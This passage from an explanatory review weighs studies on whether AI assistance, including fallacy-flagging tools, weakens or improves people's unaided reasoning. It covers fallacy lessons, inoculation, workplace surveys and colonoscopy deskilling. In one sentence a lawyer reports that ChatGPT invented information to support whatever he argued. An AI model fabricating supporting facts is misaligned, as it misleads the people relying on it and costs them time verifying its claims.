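Contrasting explanations did not help people resist wrong advice. The AI was right on about 71% of the questions. When it was wrong, people followed it about 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. A reader could likewise get better at judging arguments without help and still accept just as many wrong flags from the AI.

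A fallacy tool could try the same approach. For the man who wants a hot tub because everyone on his street has one, the usual note would be that popularity doesn't show he needs one. A contrasting note might begin, "Many readers think the neighbours must know something about hot tubs," and add that he mentions only that they own them, not that they use them. But seeing what is wrong with an argument may take more practice than learning facts about exercise, such as what pilates is good for, which people can pick up by reading.

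*Beyond Detection* (2025) also reports a benefit, this time for judging claims. People saw claims with AI explanations, with fact-checks from the website Snopes, or with neither, then judged ten new claims, half of them true, without help. Those who had seen the AI explanations were right 75.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the control group. They did better on both true and false claims, so they had not just become more suspicious. The Snopes group did best, with a published overall score of 78.6%, though its scores on true and false claims average 81.6%. The test came right after the main task, so the study does not show whether the gain lasted.

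### What the others had to learn from

The studies with a no-AI group seem to disagree partly because they differed in what that group could learn from.

| Study and kind of help | What people without AI had | Time before test | Unaided result, AI against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, contrasting explanations | The questions alone | None | 47% against 32% |
| Buçinca and colleagues, ordinary explanations | The questions alone | None | 39% against 32%, not significant |
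| *Beyond Detection*, AI explanations | The claims alone | None | 76% against 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | Practice, with solutions after mistakes | None | 71% against 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Practice and general test-taking tips | None | 76% against 89% |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Practice, textbook and notes | None | About 27% against 32% |
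| Bastani and colleagues, tutoring chatbot | Practice, textbook and notes | None | About equal |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, tutor with the three-in-a-row rule | Practice, videos and worked solutions | About a week | About 3 points higher, marginal |

AI help did best when compared with no instruction. It did worst where people would otherwise have practised with textbooks, solutions or tips, and where they could get answers by asking the AI. The studies also differ in their tasks and participants, so this is a pattern in a few results, not a tested explanation.

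If it holds, flags could have opposite effects in different settings. Someone reading the news at home gets no feedback on her reasoning, so even a brief explanation beside a flag might teach her something. A student in a reasoning class would otherwise look for the fallacies herself and hear from a teacher whether she was right, so the same flags would replace better practice.

### Teaching fallacies without AI

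A person who wants to judge arguments better could take a lesson instead of using a flagging tool. Hruschka and Appel (2023), in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, tested a lesson that took about half an hour. They randomly assigned 116 German undergraduates to a text-based lesson either on five fallacies (including slippery slopes and false causes) or on fake news. The fallacy lesson explained an example of each fallacy and gave two or three questions for recognising it. Students then described each fallacy in their own words and answered quiz questions with feedback.

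Seven to ten days later, the students who had studied fallacies were much better at spotting and explaining them. The effect size was 1.07, meaning the groups' averages differed by 1.07 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the fallacy group outscored about 86% of the other group. No AI study described above found nearly as large an effect on unaided skill. Contrasting explanations had an effect size of 0.65 compared with no AI and 0.35 compared with ordinary explanations.

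The comparison somewhat favors the lesson, because the fallacy test measured just what the lesson had taught. The test had twelve fallacious arguments and three sound ones, and the sound ones did not count towards the score. Students who had learned to suspect every argument would have lost no points for it, though they would still have had to explain each flaw to score well. The delay was also a weaker test of retention than it seems, because the second session began with four of the lesson's quiz questions, with feedback, which gave students a short refresher just before the test.

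Both groups then rated real and fake news stories for accuracy. They told them apart about equally well, so the fallacy lesson gave students no advantage over the fake-news lesson. Students who were better at spotting fallacies also tended to be better at judging news (a correlation of 0.37), but the fake-news lesson probably helped in other ways. Every student had one of the two lessons, so Hruschka and Appel could not measure how much either lesson helped.

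In a related approach, which psychologists call inoculation, people see weakened examples of manipulation in advance, with an explanation of how it works, so that they will recognise the real thing. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a review, contrasts this with labels, which people usually see alongside the message. A fallacy flag is such a label, while a fallacy lesson is closer to inoculation.

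Hruschka and Appel planned their experiment using an effect size of 0.48, which they took as the smallest in a 2017 inoculation study by John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker. With an effect of that size, the average inoculated person would do better than about 68% of the comparison group.

How long such effects last depends partly on whether people keep using what they learned. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues studied *Bad News*, a game in which players use the tricks of misinformation themselves (*Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, 2021). The effect lasted at least three months when the researchers tested players regularly, but was no longer significant after two months without regular tests. In experiments with more than 11,000 people, Maertens and others (2025) found that inoculation by text or video could still work after a month, that the effect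 of games faded faster, and that reminders helped the effects last.

Flags might therefore be useful after a lesson, as reminders of what it taught. But the tests that sustained the effect required people to judge for themselves, which a flag that names the fallacy does not. A tool would be closer to those tests if it sometimes hid its flags until readers had marked the fallacies they noticed.

Critics also object that inoculation makes people suspicious instead of discerning. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier experiments with inoculation games and found that players had mostly become more likely to call any news false, including true news. Fallacy lessons could similarly make people more likely to reject sound arguments, and the scoring in Hruschka and Appel's test would not have shown this.

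### Fallacy flags remain untested

None of the studies in this section tested fallacy flags, and no published trial appears to have measured how well people judge new arguments after the flags are taken away. Before their experiment, Lim and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with fallacies, but the study ended with a survey and an interview. Shi and colleagues relied on users' ratings of their tutor.

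Such self-reports are a poor substitute for a test. In the Turkish trial, students who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, though they did worse on the exam. Those who had used the tutoring version thought it had improved their exam results, but it had not. In the exercise experiment, people's sense of their own competence did not correlate with how much they had learned.

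## Surveys and records of everyday AI use

The studies that took the AI away lasted from a few minutes to a month, but many people use AI for years. Surveys and workplace records can cover that longer period. They give weaker evidence about cause and effect, because people or their employers chose whether to use AI, and users may have differed from non-users from the start.

### What workers report about their own thinking

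Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. Participants described a total of 936 tasks they had done with AI. The researchers defined critical thinking using Bloom's taxonomy, a classification common in education that lists six mental activities: recalling facts, understanding them, applying them to new problems, breaking problems down, combining ideas, and evaluating the result. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made each activity take more or less effort.

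Survey respondents reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks they did with AI. They also said that AI usually reduced the effort required, most often for understanding (79% of answers) and least often for evaluating (55%).

People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to say they had thought critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For example, a person who would otherwise report it in 60% of tasks would report it in about 43%. People who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to report critical thinking, with about 30% higher odds for each extra point.

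Reported effort followed a similar pattern. People with more confidence in the AI said it saved them more effort in five of the six activities, especially in evaluating. Those with more confidence in themselves reported more effort in applying and evaluating the AI's answers. These differences were small, at most about a quarter of a step on the five-step effort scale for each additional point of confidence.

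Task difficulty could explain much of this. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling in an email, and the next day asks it which law applies to a contract. She will probably trust it more with the spelling, which also gives her less to think about. Her higher confidence would then coincide with less critical thinking, even if neither affected the other. Lee and colleagues accounted for the broad type of task but not its difficulty, and they state that their analysis does not establish causation.

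The answers are also hard to interpret. People who think highly of their own ability may be more willing to say that they thought critically. "Less effort" could mean that the AI helped people think, that it thought for them, or that they didn't bother. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused the effort of doing a task with the effort of thinking critically about it.

Participants also described a shift towards checking, in which they verified information the AI had gathered or fitted its proposed solutions to their needs. Of the 319, 114 mentioned comparing the AI's output with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 mentioned looking up the sources it cited. A lawyer complained that ChatGPT invented information to support whatever he was arguing, so he lost valuable time verifying it. Others did not check because they trusted the AI (83 people), could not judge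 its output (58) or had no time (44).

If AI leaves the checking to people, a fallacy-flagging tool takes over some of that checking too. A worker who has a chatbot write a report and then runs a flagging tool on it may feel that she has checked the reasoning, but she has done so only if she examines the flags. In the survey, people with less confidence in their ability to evaluate AI output were less likely to report critical thinking. They may also most want a tool to do the evaluating.

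### Heavy users and critical-thinking scores

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) reports that among 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media, those who said they used AI more had lower critical-thinking scores. Gerlich attributes this correlation largely to cognitive offloading. The news site PsyPost gave the same explanation in its headline, "AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading" (Dolan, 2025).

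However, the scores do not measure how well people reason. Gerlich drew partly on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which gives people problems to solve, but the survey's eight critical-thinking questions have no right answers. They ask, for example, how often people evaluate their sources and how confident they are that they can recognise fake news, so a careless but confident reader could score higher than a careful reader who has doubts.

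Four of the eight questions also ask how people treat information from AI, such as whether they question its assumptions. People who trust AI will tend to use it more and question it less, which would produce some correlation even if they reasoned as well as everyone else. The questions about offloading are mostly about search engines, smartphones and other digital devices rather than AI, so a person who keeps a shopping list on her phone gets a higher score.

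The published figures are also inconsistent. One table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 and another as −0.68. If −0.68 were correct, AI use alone would account for 46% of the variation in scores. But Gerlich's regression, which combined AI use with several other factors, accounted for only 24%, and adding factors cannot reduce that share, so −0.49 fits the rest of the analysis better. The interview section also quotes two high-school graduates, although the participant table lists nobody with less than some college education.

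In *Correction* (September 2025), Gerlich replaced a table that had duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The other table still has no row for AI use, although according to the text it shows how critical-thinking scores vary with AI use. Its figures for education and gender also match those in the replacement table, which is instead about how often people read books, solve puzzles or do other demanding mental activities.

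According to the University of Maine at Presque Isle web page *Highly-Cited “AI Erodes Critical Thinking” Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, N. Pookins argued in February 2026 that Gerlich's sample was unrepresentative, that the survey recorded beliefs instead of performance, and that many questions were redundant. Nearly half of the participants had doctorates, which supports the first objection, and the questionnaire confirms the second. Pookins also suspected that AI had written the paper, but the weaknesses of the data do not depend on whether it did.

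Even with a proper reasoning test, the correlation could arise through reverse causation, since people who dislike effortful thinking may choose AI more often. Imagine 100 people who enjoy such thinking and score 70 on a test, and 100 who dislike it and score 50. Suppose that 20 of the first group and 80 of the second use AI every day, and that it changes nobody's score. The daily users would average 54 and the others 66, a 12-point gap that AI did not cause. In the Iffy-Or-Not trial, people with a lower need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) did use the extension more.

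Gerlich attributes about 60% of the link between AI use and critical thinking to offloading, but he assumes that AI use came first. Participants answered all the questions at one time, so their answers cannot show whether it did. Age could also contribute to the link, because younger participants used AI more and scored lower on critical thinking.

In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, most of them students, and improved on self-ratings by giving them seven short reasoning problems, including the bat-and-ball puzzle. Participants solved 68% of the problems on average. Those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower (correlation of −0.36).

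With so few participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.68 to slightly above zero. The statement about patience also assumes that AI is the cause. Someone who has always found such problems frustrating may blame AI for it, but would have scored no better before chatbots existed. Bari and colleagues also sorted participants into three types of user. The group they called over-reliant had the lowest average score, but people with mixed habits had the highest, ahead of the "balanced support-seekers", who seemed to make some effort before turning to AI. The sample is too small for either result to reveal much about which habits are best. The problems were puzzles with numerical answers, so the study did not test how well people judge other people's arguments.

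### Doctors before and after AI

Rani and colleagues noted that doctors may also lose skill after using AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. It covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the tool, and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

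Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The six-point fall was statistically significant, and the true difference could plausibly be between about 2 and 10 percentage points.

This is stronger evidence than a survey because it records what doctors found rather than what they said about themselves. It also compares the same doctors before and after the tool was introduced. The centres introduced it for everyone, so the result can't come from less careful doctors choosing to use it. After that, the examination date determined whether the tool was on, which should have stopped doctors from saving it for difficult patients.

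But the patients examined before and after the tool arrived may have differed. The later group was slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. It also included more men, who have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex, but they did not know why about 37% of the patients had come for an examination. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which made room for people on the waiting list. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

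That increase could have affected the doctors too. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, that the study did not report withdrawal time, which is how long doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they pull the camera back. If busier doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Chance may also have contributed to the fall, which was largest at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%. An unusually high rate tends to come down by itself.

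After the tool arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. This drop is hard to explain by lost skill alone. If the patients were alike and the tool helped, the rate should have risen. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors had become less attentive even with the tool on. A comparison with centres that never introduced AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

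A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

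| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the tool. They seem to have kept part of the gain without it, but three doctors who had started with low rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. After adjusting for which doctor did each examination, the researchers found almost no change from the group's starting level. The tool therefore improved the doctors' assisted accuracy without clearly changing their unaided accuracy. Similarly, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

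The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss as large as the one reported in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to roughly 23% or a rise to roughly 31%. The trial had no group that went without AI throughout, and it left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the easiest to miss. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas after the tool was introduced as before, so whatever they missed was probably less dangerous.

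The two studies also differ in what "without AI" meant. The Norwegian doctors had lost the tool altogether, while the Polish doctors had it on some days and not others. A doctor who expects the tool back tomorrow may look less carefully today. That lapse of attention might disappear once the doctor knew the tool was gone for good.

### From polyps to arguments

Reading a page with fallacy flags resembles performing a colonoscopy with an AI tool in some ways, because a person searches mostly ordinary material for a few suspicious spots and a program marks some of them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when an AI tool was marking polyps. One Iffy-Or-Not user feared a similar effect, in which readers look only at highlighted sentences.

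Checking a text for fallacies resembles a colonoscopy mostly in the search for something suspicious. A laboratory can examine tissue and establish whether a growth is an adenoma, but no such test can establish whether the parent's message about the iPhone contains a fallacy. The colonoscopy studies are therefore better evidence about noticing suspicious sentences than about judging them.

Research on doctors gives another reason for caution. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, separates visual detection from open-ended reasoning. In one randomised trial, an AI tool raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the review's only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If AI help affects the two kinds of task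 so differently while people use it, its effects after they stop may differ too. Sánchez treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation.

### What records of use can show

Surveys can also record what people use AI for. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 28% of the examples were about getting advice, a category that includes asking AI to check whether a piece of work meets certain rules. The researchers asked each person for one example of advice, one of finding information and one of creating something, so the 28% does not measure how much of AI use at work is for advice. Among the 22 people in Bari and colleagues' study, nine said they usually tried to solve a difficult problem before turning to AI, nine said they thought briefly first, and three said they asked AI immediately.

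Lee and colleagues suggest that developers collect such information inside their tools. The log of a fallacy-flagging extension could show how often readers open an explanation, or how often writers change a flagged sentence. But if readers opened half as many explanations after a year, the log would not show whether they had learned the fallacies, begun to accept the tags without reading further, or stopped paying attention because too many flags were wrong.
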